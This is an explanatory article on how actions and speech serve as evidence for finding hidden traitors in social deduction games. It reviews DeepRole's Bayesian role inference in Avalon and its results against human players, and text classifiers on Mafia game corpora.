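# Actions versus words as evidence for identifying hidden traitors in social deduction games

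## The two kinds of evidence in a hidden-traitor game

In social deduction games, a few players secretly work against the rest. Dmitry Davidoff, then a psychology student at Moscow State University, created the best-known early one, Mafia, in 1986. Later games kept its division between a small group of traitors, who usually know one another, and a larger group of loyal players, who usually know only their own role and have to work out whom to trust.

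Loyal players have two kinds of evidence about who the traitors are, what people do and what they say. Researchers have built programs that use actions, statements, or both. The usefulness of each depends a good deal on the rules, because some games produce a long public record and others produce almost none.

### Avalon

Don Eskridge's *The Resistance: Avalon* (2012) produces the longest record of evidence of the games described here. In a five-player game, three players are loyal and two are traitors. The traitors know each other. One loyal player is Merlin, who knows who the traitors are, and one traitor is the Assassin, a role that matters only at the end.

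The game has at most five missions, with teams of two, three, two, three and three players. A leader proposes a team and the players argue about it. Then all five vote at the same time, and everyone sees who approved and who rejected. If a majority approves, the team goes on the mission. If not, the next player proposes a team. The traitors win if five teams are rejected in one round.

Each member of an approved team then secretly plays a success or fail card. Loyal players must play success, while traitors can play either, and one fail card makes the mission fail. Everyone learns how many fail cards were played, but not who played them. The traitors win if three missions fail, and the loyal side wins if three succeed, unless the Assassin can then name Merlin, in which case the traitors win. Merlin therefore has to guide the others without being so obviously right that the Assassin can identify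 him.

Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games*, used this five-player version to test DeepRole, a program that plays without reading or writing any text. Games with more players often add Morgana, a traitor, and Percival, a loyal player who learns which two people are Merlin and Morgana but not which is which.

### Werewolf, Secret Hitler and Among Us

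Werewolf is the same game as Mafia. At night the traitors secretly agree on a player to kill. By day the survivors talk and then vote to eliminate a suspect. The loyal players win by eliminating every traitor, and the traitors usually win once they equal the others in number. Many versions include a seer, a loyal player who can secretly check someone's role at night.

In Secret Hitler, the loyal players are Liberals and the traitors are Fascists, one of whom is Hitler. Each round, a President nominates a Chancellor and everyone votes on the pair. If the vote passes, the President draws three policy tiles, secretly discards one and passes the other two to the Chancellor, who secretly discards another and enacts the last. The Liberals win if five Liberal policies are enacted or Hitler is killed. The Fascists win if six Fascist policies are enacted, or if Hitler is elected Chancellor once three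 Fascist policies are in force.

Among Us is a video game whose original map is a spaceship. Loyal crewmates do small repair tasks while one to three impostors pretend to work, sabotage equipment and kill crewmates when nobody is looking. Anyone who finds a body can call a meeting, where the players talk and vote on whom to eject.

| Game | What everyone sees | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Avalon | Each proposal, each vote by name, the number of fail cards | Who played which card |
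| Werewolf/Mafia | The day's votes, the deaths, and in many versions the dead player's role | The traitors' night discussion, the seer's findings |
| Secret Hitler | Nominations, votes by name, the enacted policy | The discarded tiles, the true result of a loyalty check |
| Among Us | Reported bodies, the outcome of meetings | Most movement and most kills, except to whoever was nearby |

On the first morning of a Werewolf game, the players know little beyond who was killed in the night. By the same point in Avalon, after one mission, they have at least one proposal, five votes and a mission result.

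### What counts as an action

Action evidence is what players do within the rules: proposals, votes, mission results and eliminations. Dialogue evidence is what they say, including claims, accusations and defences, and how they word them. These categories apply however the game data is stored. *Game Arena* (2026), a platform on which language models play games against each other, keeps votes, messages and uses of special abilities for its eight-player Werewolf in a single log, with separate visibility settings for each event, but the votes are still action evidence and the messages are still dialogue evidence.

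Talk is nearly unrestricted in these games. Under the rules of *The Resistance*, Avalon's parent game, players may say anything at any time. They may lie about the card they hold, but Dized's *The Resistance: Avalon*, an online guide to Avalon's rules, forbids showing it because that would break the game. Economists call such messages cheap talk, meaning that the sender gives up nothing by sending them and isn't bound by them.

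In Among Us, the same kill can be action evidence for one player and verbal evidence for another. A crewmate who sees the kill has excellent evidence, though special roles that can take on another player's appearance weaken it slightly. Crewmates who were elsewhere have only the witness's word, and an impostor can make the same accusation. Similarly, the village in Werewolf learns what the seer knows through a claim that any traitor could also make.

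Actions can provide hard constraints or soft evidence. A hard constraint makes some role assignments impossible. A failed Avalon mission does this because loyal players cannot play fail cards. If a mission has two fail cards, at least two traitors were on it. Soft evidence only makes some assignments more likely than others. Votes and proposals are soft evidence because a loyal player can approve a bad team by mistake and a traitor can reject one to appear loyal. A successful mission is also soft evidence because a traitor can play success to stay hidden, although this gives the loyal side a point.

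*CSP4SDG* (Xu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) divides the evidence in much this way for a program that infers roles. Fail cards are hard constraints that rule out some role assignments, while votes, proposals and spoken claims adjust the weights of those that remain. In the paper's Mafia data, a night death is also a hard constraint, because it shows that the victim was not in the mafia. *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues, 2025) uses the terms differently and calls a failed mission a soft constraint, because many assignments remain possible after it. The failure still permanently rules out the others, whatever players say later.

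Small details of the rules can greatly affect what an action proves. Unlike a failed mission, an enacted Fascist policy in Secret Hitler doesn't prove that a traitor was involved. The deck starts with eleven Fascist tiles and six Liberal ones, so the first President has about a 24% chance of drawing three Fascist tiles, in which case even two honest Liberals must enact one. *The Rules of Secret Hitler* list the President, the Chancellor and the deck as possible causes. But once three Fascist policies are in force, any newly elected Chancellor whose election doesn't end the game is certainly not Hitler.

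### Updating after a failed mission

An observer's belief is the probability they give to each possible assignment of roles. Bayes' rule says how to revise it after an event:

P(roles | event) = P(event | roles) × P(roles) / P(event)

The new probability of each assignment is its old probability multiplied by how likely the event would have been if that assignment were true, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

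In a five-player game with two traitors, suppose player 3 is loyal and has no other information. From player 3's perspective, the traitors must be two of players 1, 2, 4 and 5, which leaves six possible pairs: {1,2}, {1,4}, {1,5}, {2,4}, {2,5} and {4,5}. Each of these four players appears in three of the six pairs, so each is a traitor with probability 1/2.

Now players 1 and 2 go on a mission and it fails. At least one of them is a traitor, which rules out only the pair {4,5}. If the other five pairs are equally likely, players 1 and 2 each appear in three of the five, so the probability that each is a traitor rises to 3/5. Players 4 and 5 each appear in two, so theirs falls to 2/5.

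That is a smaller shift than many people would expect. Player 3 knows that at least one of players 1 and 2 is a traitor, but must still give player 4 a 40% chance of being one.

The equal weighting is an assumption, and the cards can upset it. Suppose each traitor on a mission plays fail with probability *q*, independently of the other, and exactly one fail card turns up. A pair with one member on the team produces that result with probability *q*. The pair {1,2} produces it with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*), because one of the two must hold back. These are equal only when *q* is 1/2. At *q* = 0.7 the pair {1,2} becomes less likely than the others, and players 1 and 2 end up at about 0.57. (Two fail cards would have settled the matter outright.)

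Soft evidence goes through the same formula. Suppose player 4 had voted to approve the team of 1 and 2, and that traitors approve a team containing their partner 80% of the time, while loyal players approve it 60% of the time (both rates are invented). If we return to equal weights for the five pairs and count only this vote, the probability that player 4 is a traitor rises from 0.40 to 0.47, and all five pairs remain possible.

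Ruling out {4,5} required only the rules of the game. The 80% and 60% used to interpret the vote come from a model of how traitors and loyal players behave, and if that model is wrong, so is the 0.47. Serrino and colleagues' formula for the full game combines both steps. It starts with equal probability on all 60 ways to assign the roles in a five-player game, sets the impossible assignments to zero, and weights the rest by how likely each player's moves would be given their assigned role.

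Hard constraints get much stronger in combination. Rahimirad and colleagues give an example with five players, two of whom are traitors. A mission by Alice and Bob fails, and then a mission by Carol and Dave fails. Each team had at least one traitor and there are only two, so Eve, who sat out both missions, must be loyal. They report that two smaller versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 failed to make this deduction.

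### How to keep score

The win rate, the share of games that an agent's team wins, is the easiest number to collect, but it has no natural baseline of 50%. In the all-human Avalon games that Serrino and colleagues collected, the loyal side won 40.3% and the traitors 59.7%. In a six-player version without Merlin, Rahimirad and colleagues found that loyal teams playing at random won none of their games, even against traitors who also played at random. A win rate is therefore informative only when compared with that of another agent in the same seats against the same opponents.

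Winning is also an indirect measure of finding traitors. In five-player Avalon, a loyal leader who knows nothing and picks one partner at random gets a two-person team without traitors half the time. A loyal side that has identified both traitors still loses a third of the time if the Assassin guesses blindly among the three loyal players.

Persuasion matters as well. A player who has worked out the truth has one vote in five and must persuade two others, and a traitor can talk people out of a correct suspicion. Rahimirad and colleagues saw something like this when they ran loyal agents on two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 language model. The larger model won less often, and in the chat logs its agents gave in when traitors asked to be on the team.

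Role accuracy addresses the question more directly. Xu and colleagues measure it in two ways. Marginal accuracy is the average probability that an observer gives to each player's true role. MAP ("maximum a posteriori") accuracy is the share of players whose roles are correct in the observer's single most probable full assignment. In the example above, player 3's marginal accuracy, averaged over the other four players, starts at 0.50. Its expected value after the failed mission is 0.52, so one hard constraint early in the game improves marginal accuracy very little.

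The chance level for role accuracy depends on the game and on what the guesser knows. For an outsider with only public information, Xu and colleagues put random guessing at 0.27 in six-player Avalon, where the guess must name exact roles, and at 0.68 in Mafia, where there are only two roles and most players are loyal. Someone who knows only that one player in five is a traitor, and guesses in that proportion, scores 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68. A score of 0.70 would therefore be well above chance in Avalon but only slightly above it in Mafia. Private knowledge also raises the chance level, to 0.40 for Merlin and 1.00 for a mafia member.

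A third measure uses votes as evidence of what players believe. Rahimirad and colleagues treat each vote on a proposed team as a prediction, where rejecting the team means predicting that it contains a traitor. Precision is the share of rejected teams that had a traitor, recall is the share of traitor-containing teams that the player rejected, and F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

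The F1 score expected by chance depends on how many proposed teams contain a traitor. In a six-player game with two traitors, 60% of all possible two-person teams contain one, as do 14 of the 15 possible four-person teams. If leaders proposed teams at random, a player who rejected every team would score 0.75 on the two-person teams and 0.97 on the four-person teams, while one who voted by coin flip would score about 0.55 and 0.65. Real leaders choose more carefully, which lowers these figures by an unknown amount. It is therefore safest to compare F1 scores between agents in the same round. Votes also reflect beliefs imperfectly, since a loyal player facing the fifth proposal of a round may approve a team they distrust to avoid losing the game immediately.

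*Beyond Survival* (2025), a Werewolf benchmark for language models, scores a model's votes by comparing them with those of the winning faction. This avoids judging a model by whether its own team won. But winners can be lucky or merely persuasive, so agreeing with them doesn't necessarily mean identifying the traitors correctly.

### Votes come after talk

Human players' actions are not independent of their words, because people vote after talking. Switching off the chat therefore wouldn't show what the actions were worth alone. In Secret Hitler, players can discuss a proposed government until the last vote is in, and in Avalon they argue about a team before voting on it.

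Suppose one player makes a good case against player 2, and two others then reject every team that includes player 2. An observer who reads only the votes never sees the argument, but the votes partly reflect it. The same was true in Serrino and colleagues' games with people, where the humans could chat freely while the program processed none of the chat. The results show what a program can do without reading the chat, but not how well it would do if nobody had talked, because the conversation had already influenced the human votes it read.

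Players spend much of their talk on who voted for what and which mission failed, so a transcript also contains a good part of the action record, even when the researcher leaves out the log. Adding chat to a log of human play measures what the words add beyond their effect on the votes, which may be much less than the conversation contributed to the game.

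## DeepRole: a silent agent among human players

DeepRole plays five-player Avalon using only actions as evidence, and it neither reads nor writes text. Jack Serrino and Max Kleiman-Weiner built it with two colleagues at MIT and Harvard, then let people play with it on a popular Avalon website, where they could chat freely. The trial comes close to testing whether a player who ignores the talk can keep up with players who hear it, although some of that talk had already influenced the human votes that DeepRole used as evidence.

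### A probability for each of sixty assignments

A group of five contains ten possible pairs of traitors. Either traitor can be the Assassin, and any of the three loyal players can be Merlin, so there are 10 × 2 × 3 = 60 ways to deal the roles. DeepRole stores a probability for each, starting at 1/60.

These 60 numbers describe what an outsider should believe after seeing the public record. A player at the table can improve on this a little by ruling out every assignment that contradicts their own card. That leaves an ordinary loyal player with 24 assignments: six possible pairs of traitors, two ways to choose the Assassin and two candidates for Merlin.

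After each event, Serrino and colleagues' program applies Bayes' rule to every assignment in this form:

new belief ∝ starting probability × possible × L₁ × L₂ × L₃ × L₄ × L₅

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and the program rescales the 60 results at the end. "Possible" is 1 if the assignment fits the record and 0 if it doesn't. Each player has an L, which is the probability that someone with the player's assigned role and the knowledge that comes with it would have made the same moves.

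Suppose player 4 approved a team of players 1 and 2. In the assignments where 1 and 2 are the traitors and player 4 is Merlin, L₄ is probably small, because Merlin knows they are traitors and has little reason to send them. L₄ is larger if player 4 is instead an ordinary loyal player, who couldn't have known.

A list of whole role assignments keeps information that five separate suspicion scores, one for each player, would lose. There are exactly two traitors, so evidence that clears one player must make somebody else more suspect, and the list accounts for this automatically.

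### Why impossible assignments need their own term

The "possible" term is needed because DeepRole calculates each player's likelihood separately. Under some assignments, each player's actions are possible individually but impossible in combination, so none of the likelihoods is zero even though the assignment couldn't have produced the record.

Suppose players 1 and 2 go on a mission and one fail card turns up. If the traitors are players 4 and 5, then players 1 and 2 are both loyal, so the program scores each of them as having played success with probability 1, and their cards contribute 1 × 1 = 1. If the traitors are players 1 and 4, and a traitor in player 1's position would play fail 70% of the time (an invented rate), the cards contribute 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. The first assignment of roles would then score higher than the second, even though the fail card rules it out.

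Multiplying the probability of each impossible assignment by zero fixes this. The failure of that one mission eliminates 18 of the 60 assignments from the public belief, because neither traitor was on the team in those 18.

Poker programs don't need this step, as Serrino and colleagues point out in their conference slides. Poker players' cards are hidden, but their bets are all public, so the program has no hidden moves to reconstruct. In Avalon, players choose their mission cards secretly. If a two-player mission fails and only one of the two is a traitor in a given assignment of roles, that player must have played the fail card, and DeepRole scores the move as though it had been played face up.

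### Where the likelihoods come from

To infer roles from votes, a program needs an estimate of how often a traitor or a loyal player would cast each vote. Serrino and colleagues' DeepRole computes a strategy for every role and treats the other players as if they followed these strategies, rather than using frequencies measured in human games.

DeepRole uses counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which researchers had already used to build strong poker programs. The program starts with an arbitrary strategy and plays the game against itself. At every decision, it compares what each available action would have scored with what the current strategy scored. The difference is the "regret" for not choosing that action. The program adds up these regrets over many rounds and favours the actions with the largest totals. For example, if a traitor on a mission has totals of 3 for success and 1 for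 fail, the next round's strategy plays success 75% of the time. DeepRole's variant of CFR also resets negative totals to zero, so that an action that did badly in earlier rounds can be played again soon after it starts doing well.

"Counterfactual" means that the program weights each situation by the probability that the deal and the other players' choices would lead there, leaving out the player's own choices. The program can therefore improve its play even in situations that its current strategy tends to avoid.

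A strategy that at worst ties against any opponent is guaranteed only for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. MIT News' *Bot can beat humans in multiplayer hidden-role games* describes the outcome as such a strategy, but Avalon has five players, and Serrino and colleagues say that CFR need not reach an equilibrium when there are more than two. They had to test the resulting strategy by experiment.

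DeepRole works out both sides' strategies together, so its calculations include traitors who play success when that helps them and vote for teams that make them look loyal. It therefore doesn't take every successful mission as proof of innocence. According to MIT News, the program also estimates how an outside observer would interpret its own moves. After a two-person mission fails, for example, it will probably not propose the same pair again, since everyone else knows that one of them is a traitor.

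The weakness is that real people may not play like DeepRole. A loyal human who approves teams out of impatience, or who always includes a friend, makes moves that DeepRole's strategy would rarely or never make. If that strategy makes those moves more often as a traitor than as a loyal player, the formula raises the probability that the person is a traitor. The likelihoods don't account for loyal players who are bad at the game.

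### Training without human games

Avalon is far too large in practice to run CFR over the whole game. Serrino and colleagues count at least 10⁵⁵ situations that a player could tell apart, compared with about 10⁴⁷ positions in chess. DeepRole therefore calculates from one proposal to the next and uses neural networks to estimate how good the position is from there on.

There are 45 of these value networks, one for each combination of score and proposal number. At any proposal, each side has won zero, one or two missions, which gives nine possible scores, and each round allows five proposals. Each network takes as input the current proposer and the current belief over the 60 assignments.

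Serrino and colleagues trained the networks from the end of the game backwards. Near the end, CFR can play out every possible continuation to a result. They trained the final stage's networks on those results, then used these networks in place of the ending while CFR solved the stage before, and so on back to the first proposal. For each network, they generated 120,000 positions with randomly chosen beliefs and ran 1,500 rounds of CFR on each position. The whole process took about 48 hours on 480 processor cores and used no human games.

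The networks also have an unusual final layer, which estimates only the loyal team's chance of winning under each assignment. Because Avalon has only one winning side, that chance determines every player's expected payoff under the assignment. According to the slides, this means estimating 60 values instead of 300. The networks made smaller errors on new positions and needed less training data than networks with a more conventional final layer.

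### Removing the deduction

Serrino and colleagues tested these parts by removing them. One reduced version had a conventional final layer in place of the special one. A second version also lacked the deduction step, so impossible assignments kept whatever probability the likelihoods gave them. The full program was the strongest and the version without deduction was the weakest. The two reduced versions differed only in the deduction step, so deduction accounts for the gap between them.

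The researchers ranked the versions using a simulated population of players, in which strategies that win more often become more common. This is a reasonable way to compare agents in a five-player game, where a strategy's value depends on the other players, but it measures wins rather than how many more traitors the full program identified. Impossible role assignments also distort the planning, because the program keeps preparing for games that can't be happening, so some of the drop in performance may come from worse decisions rather than worse suspicions.

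Comparing DeepRole with LogicBot, a simpler program that uses only hard constraints, gives some idea of what soft evidence adds. When loyal, LogicBot lists the role assignments that fit the record, picks one at random and proposes a team of players who are loyal in it. It approves a team only if the proposer and all the members are loyal in a randomly picked assignment, or if it's the last proposal of the round. A failed mission shortens the list, but a suspicious vote doesn't change it.

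DeepRole did better than LogicBot, and in most groups it also did better than the other programs Serrino and colleagues tried, including a random player and two tree-search programs. They simulated more than 20,000 games for each group. Whenever at least two of the other four players were DeepRole agents, adding another DeepRole agent gave a higher win rate than adding any of the rivals. But LogicBot proposed teams at random when it played a traitor, and it could not plan. Some of DeepRole's advantage over it must come from these weaknesses, and the experiments don't separate that part from the advantage of reading votes.

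### The games on ProAvalon

ProAvalon.com is a website where people play Avalon and talk in a public chat. Serrino and colleagues connected DeepRole to it and collected 2,189 games that mixed humans with one to four DeepRole agents.

The paper's main results cover groups of four players of the same kind plus a fifth, who was either a human or DeepRole. Each figure is the percentage of games that the fifth player's side won, with its standard error (roughly, how much it would typically vary by chance) and the sample size in brackets. The column of leads is calculated from the paper's figures.

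| Other four players | Role of the fifth | DeepRole as fifth | Human as fifth | DeepRole's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | Either | 60.0 ± 5.5 (80) | 48.1 ± 1.2 (1,675) | 11.9 ± 5.6 |
| Humans | Loyal | 51.4 ± 8.2 (37) | 40.3 ± 1.5 (1,005) | 11.1 ± 8.3 |
| Humans | Traitor | 67.4 ± 7.1 (43) | 59.7 ± 1.9 (670) | 7.7 ± 7.3 |
| DeepRole agents | Either | 46.9 ± 0.6 (7,500) | 38.8 ± 1.3 (1,451) | 8.1 ± 1.4 |
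| DeepRole agents | Loyal | 34.4 ± 0.7 (4,500) | 25.6 ± 1.5 (856) | 8.8 ± 1.7 |
| DeepRole agents | Traitor | 65.6 ± 0.9 (3,000) | 57.8 ± 2.0 (595) | 7.8 ± 2.2 |

DeepRole is ahead in every row. Serrino and colleagues conclude that it outperforms people both as a teammate and as an opponent. A conference reviewer of their paper wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, DeepRole was the first method to surpass human performance in a multiplayer game with hidden actions. MIT News reported that the program had played against people in more than 4,000 rounds.

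The sample sizes are easy to misread because the table counts every seat in groups made up entirely of humans or entirely of DeepRole agents, so 1,675 seats come from 335 games and 7,500 from 1,500. Adding those games to the 2,189 mixed games gives 4,024, which may be the source of the figure in MIT News. If so, that figure includes all-human and all-bot games. DeepRole played only 80 games as the sole bot among four humans, the setting in which ignoring the chat could really hurt it.

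### Does DeepRole beat people?

On the face of it, 60.0% against 48.1% is a lead of a little over two standard errors, which many researchers would accept as a real difference. But DeepRole had a lucky deal. Two players in five are traitors, so it should have been one in about 32 of the 80 games, and it was one in 43. Traitors win more often than loyal players whoever is playing them. (Chance would produce an imbalance that large in the traitors' direction only about once in a hundred such samples, and the paper gives no explanation for it.)

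Serrino and colleagues don't correct for this, but their table has everything needed to do so. With the normal mix of roles, DeepRole's win rate would have been

0.6 × 51.4% + 0.4 × 67.4% = 57.8%

The lead shrinks to 9.7 points, which is 1.7 times its standard error of about 5.7. If DeepRole were exactly as good as the human it replaced, luck would produce a gap at least that large in either direction about 9% of the time. I think this gives some support, but not much, to a claim that DeepRole beat humans.

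The 43 games DeepRole played as a traitor don't show whether it can find traitors, because it knew who they were from the start. Its side won 19 of the 37 games it played as a loyal player. Its lead in those games is 11.1 points, about 1.3 standard errors, and the data are compatible with anything from a deficit of 6 points to an advantage of 28. Even this overstates the evidence, because the table counts Merlin as loyal, and Merlin, who is one of every three loyal players, also knows the traitors from the start. If DeepRole had the usual share of Merlin games, it had to work out who the traitors were in only about 25 games with four humans.

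A larger sample could have settled the matter with fairly little effort. If the 11-point lead is real, it would have reached two standard errors after a little over 100 loyal games.

The results with four DeepRole agents are much more certain. DeepRole's overall lead there is nearly six standard errors, so people did worse in the remaining seat than another copy of DeepRole would have. Counting games instead of seats makes the estimates for the separate roles less precise, because the loyal players in a game all win or lose together, but both leads stay above three standard errors.

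In that setting, the lone human could type into the chat, but no other player could read it. The result therefore compares two players who both had to rely on actions, and doesn't test whether talk would have helped. DeepRole also had an advantage that it wouldn't have among strangers. Its likelihoods assume that everyone plays DeepRole's strategy, and in these games the other four players did. When the human played, theirs were the only moves that the other players' model didn't fit.

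Everyone also knew which players were bots. A human who stayed silent throughout an Avalon game would attract suspicion, and a human traitor has to answer accusations without slipping up. Players had no reason to suspect DeepRole for its silence because they knew it couldn't speak, which may have made it easier for DeepRole to play as a traitor. But experienced players could learn its habits and watch for them, so the overall effect could go either way. Serrino and colleagues describe the site's users as avid players but had no measure of their skill, or of whether those who joined games with a bot were as skilled as those in the all-human games.

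The 80 games support the more modest claim that a player who ignored every message didn't do noticeably worse than the humans who read them. Kleiman-Weiner told MIT News that this was interesting because one might expect such games to need complicated communication, and that seems fair.

### What DeepRole believed while watching

DeepRole's beliefs can be inspected directly. Serrino and colleagues plotted the probability it assigned to the true pair of traitors throughout the game. For an ordinary loyal player, this probability starts at 1/6.

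When DeepRole played a loyal role in a group with four humans, its belief moved quickly to the correct pair of traitors in games where three missions succeeded, but it had often not identified them in games where three missions failed. This pattern is hard to interpret by itself because a correct belief helps the loyal side choose good teams, but traitors who play badly also produce clearer evidence and more successful missions.

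DeepRole then followed all-human games from the seat of a loyal human, receiving that person's observations but making no decisions. Its belief in the true pair of traitors still rose as the game progressed, and rose faster when three missions succeeded. I find this the most useful result in the paper for judging actions as evidence, because DeepRole's own play couldn't have influenced the outcome.

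DeepRole shows that the record of a human game contains enough evidence to suggest who the traitors are, even to a program that was not trained on human games.

It is less clear how strong this evidence is. The plots show belief rising, but Serrino and colleagues don't convert it into a score, such as the share of games in which the most probable pair was correct. They also didn't ask the human players whom they suspected at each stage. A person reading the chat might have reached the same belief a mission earlier or later. According to the reviews, the researchers released their code and data, so others could check.

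### Giving DeepRole a voice

Serrino told MIT News that language was the next frontier. According to the article, a modest first step would be for the bot to turn its existing probabilities into simple remarks about who was good or bad. West and Fendt (2025) built something very close to this in *An NLP Interface for Social AI Agents in The Resistance*. Their program, Avalocution, sits on top of DeepRole and gives each bot lines to say. It doesn't read what humans write, and DeepRole chooses its proposals and votes exactly as before.

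Avalocution has about 100 sentence templates, which yield more than 1,000 possible remarks once it fills in the names. Each template has an associated belief and level of confidence. "This pick has no spies" requires the speaker to be 90% sure that the proposed team is clean. "Wow, interesting pick" requires only 30% confidence that the team is clean, so it serves as a hint.

At the start of each proposal and each vote, the program takes DeepRole's public belief, removes every assignment in which the speaker is a traitor and rescales the probabilities of the rest. It discards remarks that don't fit the situation or that claim more confidence than the speaker has. It also discards remarks that the speaker is completely certain of, since these usually repeat what a failed mission has already proved. It then picks one of the remaining remarks partly at random, favouring those that closely match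 the speaker's confidence and differ from what the speaker has already conveyed. Bots talk more as more missions fail.

Every bot, including Merlin and the traitors, follows this procedure as though it were an ordinary loyal player. This solves the problem of lying, because a traitor says what a loyal player in the same seat would have said. But it also means that the remarks are no evidence of the speaker's role. By Bayes' rule, a remark changes a listener's belief about the role only if a traitor and a loyal player would make it with different probabilities, and here the probabilities are equal. The remarks can still pass on DeepRole's reading of the proposals, votes and missions to a human who hasn't worked it out.

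West and Fendt tested the program on 30 undergraduates. Each played three games with the bots, once as an ordinary loyal player, once as the Assassin and once as Merlin, and then filled in a survey. In the survey, 87% agreed that a human could reasonably have produced the remarks, 77% said the same of the picks and votes, and 90% said that the remarks made the game more fun. In the answer most relevant to evidence, 73% said the remarks had influenced their own picks and votes.

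The study doesn't show whether that influence was for the better. West and Fendt had no comparison group playing with silent bots, and they report neither win rates nor how often the students identified the traitors. Most of the students were inexperienced. Eighteen had played Avalon before, but only one had played more than 25 games, and some approved teams that must have included a traitor, given the record. A bot that explains the record might help players like these much more than it would help the regulars on ProAvalon.

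Several students found the experience more like a logic puzzle than a social game. When asked what they would improve, 77% chose games with more than one human and 63% chose bots that could understand and answer them.

West and Fendt also noticed faults in DeepRole's play that are not apparent from its win rates. Loyal bots sometimes rejected the fifth proposal of a round, which makes the traitors win. They also delayed approving the right team after everyone could tell who the traitors were. Serrino and colleagues had described a similar delay in a recorded game, where Merlin kept rejecting teams without traitors, and they took it as a deliberate attempt to look ignorant. West and Fendt are unconvinced, because ordinary loyal bots do the same and a sensible Assassin would ignore it once everyone knows the correct team.

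The traitor bots had the opposite fault. They were too quick to reject a fifth proposal, or to approve teams they would never have approved as loyal players. These votes revealed them as traitors, even though Avalocution had made their words indistinguishable from a loyal bot's.

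## Finding traitors from words alone: the Mafia text collections

DeepRole used players' actions and ignored their words. Other researchers have given a program what the players wrote and hidden how they voted. Mafia suits this test because its players do little except talk and vote, and because two collections of human games are public, one from an internet forum and one from short chats between paid strangers.

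### How well people detect lies

People are poor at telling lies from truths when they have only the speaker to go by. In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, Bond and DePaulo (2006) combined results from 24,483 judges who had no training or special aids and found that they were right 54% of the time on average. The judges recognised 47% of lies and 61% of truths, so they leaned towards believing people.

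Experiments of this kind usually contain equal numbers of lies and truths. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) examines the effects of this practice in a reanalysis of the same data. In Mafia, traitors make up much less than half of the players, which makes an accusation less reliable. If two of ten players are traitors who always lie, and the other eight never lie, a judge with Bond and DePaulo's average rates would accuse about 0.9 traitors and 3.1 loyal players. Only 23% of those accusations would be right, compared with 20% for random accusations.

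*Why do lie-catchers fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) gives two possible reasons why people fail to catch lies. They may look for the wrong signs, or there may be few good signs to find. Programs trained on games with known roles help to tell these explanations apart, because they can learn whichever signs exist.

One objection to the 54% is that the judges had nothing to check a statement against. Liars tend to avoid details that someone could verify, but counting such details is only about 60% accurate, according to Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*. Interviews designed to make lying mentally harder reach 71%, compared with 56% for standard interviews. Checking the facts, which neither method does, could help more. Mafia players can check a claim about yesterday's votes, but that means using evidence from actions.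 Without special roles, they can't check "I'm loyal" until the speaker is out of the game.

### Mafiascum: thousands of words per player

Mafiascum is a forum where people have played Mafia since 2002, usually with two weeks for each in-game day. De Ruiter and Kachergis (2018), in *The Mafiascum Dataset*, merged everything a player wrote in one game into a single document. After cleaning, they had 9,676 documents from 685 games, averaging 3,940 words each. The labels come from the forum's archives, which record each player's randomly assigned side. To avoid including confessions, the researchers removed posts after the final vote count, along with each player's last 24 hours of posts.

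For each document, they computed 20 hand-picked measures, such as sentence length and the share of pronouns. They also averaged its word vectors, which are lists of 300 numbers that are similar for words used in similar ways. They then trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, to weight all these numbers.

With both kinds of measure, the program's AUROC was 0.593. This is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen traitor's document as more suspicious than a randomly chosen loyal player's, and guessing would give 0.5. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, 0.593 corresponds to about 57% correct on equal numbers of traitors and loyal players. That is only slightly better than Bond and DePaulo's judges, although the program had far more text than a single statement.

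Longer documents helped up to a point. The score was 0.547 for documents of 50 to 999 words and 0.678 for those between 5,000 and 8,999, but lower again for longer ones. (De Ruiter and Kachergis give 0.68 in their abstract for all documents above 5,000 words. Their detailed results put that whole group at 0.651.)

De Ruiter and Kachergis did not have people read the same documents, so the program's results can't be compared directly with human performance. The nearest comparison is a forum member's analysis of games for new players. In those games, players eliminated traitors more often than chance in most situations, though not at the start of the game. De Ruiter and Kachergis point out that special roles could explain this success even if the players had no skill at reading people.

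### Forty-four short games

Ibraheem, Zhou and DeNero (2022), in *Putting the Con in Context*, recruited 460 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They kept 44 games, nearly all with two traitors among roughly ten players. The experiment assigned the roles, so the labels are again certain. Players had two and a half minutes to chat each in-game day.

The games contain very little text. Yoo and Kim (2024), in *Finding deceivers in social context with large language models*, later counted about 212 words per game in their test set, or about 22 per player. De Ruiter and Kachergis would have discarded a typical player here because they required at least 50 words.

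Ibraheem and colleagues ignored the votes and the traitors' private night chat, and trained three classifiers on 39 games. The first used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, to judge a player from their own messages. The second, also based on BERT, judged each message together with everything said before it. The third used GPT-2, an early text-generating model from OpenAI, to estimate how likely each message would be from a traitor and from a loyal player. It then applied Bayes' rule:

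P(traitor | chat) ∝ P(traitor) × P(m₁ | traitor) × P(m₂ | traitor) × …

Here m₁, m₂ and so on are the player's messages, and each probability also depends on the conversation so far. DeepRole's formula does the same with moves in place of messages. The GPT-2 version assumes that what other people say doesn't depend on this player's role, so it can't use the way a partner defends the player as evidence.

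The five remaining games had 39 players who spoke, ten of them traitors. Each program labelled its ten most suspicious players as traitors. Judging by the published scores, the two programs that read the whole conversation found five of the ten, while the one that read only a player's own messages found four. Random choice would find 2.6 on average and five or more about 6% of the time. The best accuracy was 0.74, the same as a program would get by calling everybody loyal. Ibraheem and colleagues concluded that the text didn't contain enough information for these models to identify roles reliably.

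The rankings look better. Within a game, about two players on average ranked above each traitor, compared with 3.4 in a random order. But these were validation games, and the researchers report no further test on games they had set aside.

They also left out players who never spoke, which removed an easy clue. Of the 72 silent players in the full collection, 69 were loyal, so 4% were traitors, compared with 24% of players who spoke. The players were paid strangers, and traitors may have stayed engaged simply because their role was more interesting.

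### Cues that don't travel

On Mafiascum, traitors wrote longer messages than loyal players but posted less often. They also wrote shorter sentences, used "but" and third-person pronouns more, and used "you" less. These directions follow de Ruiter and Kachergis's discussion, which is consistent about them, although the caption to the table of effects reverses them. All the differences were small. If you picked one traitor and one loyal player at random, the traitor would have the longer average message about 55% of the time.

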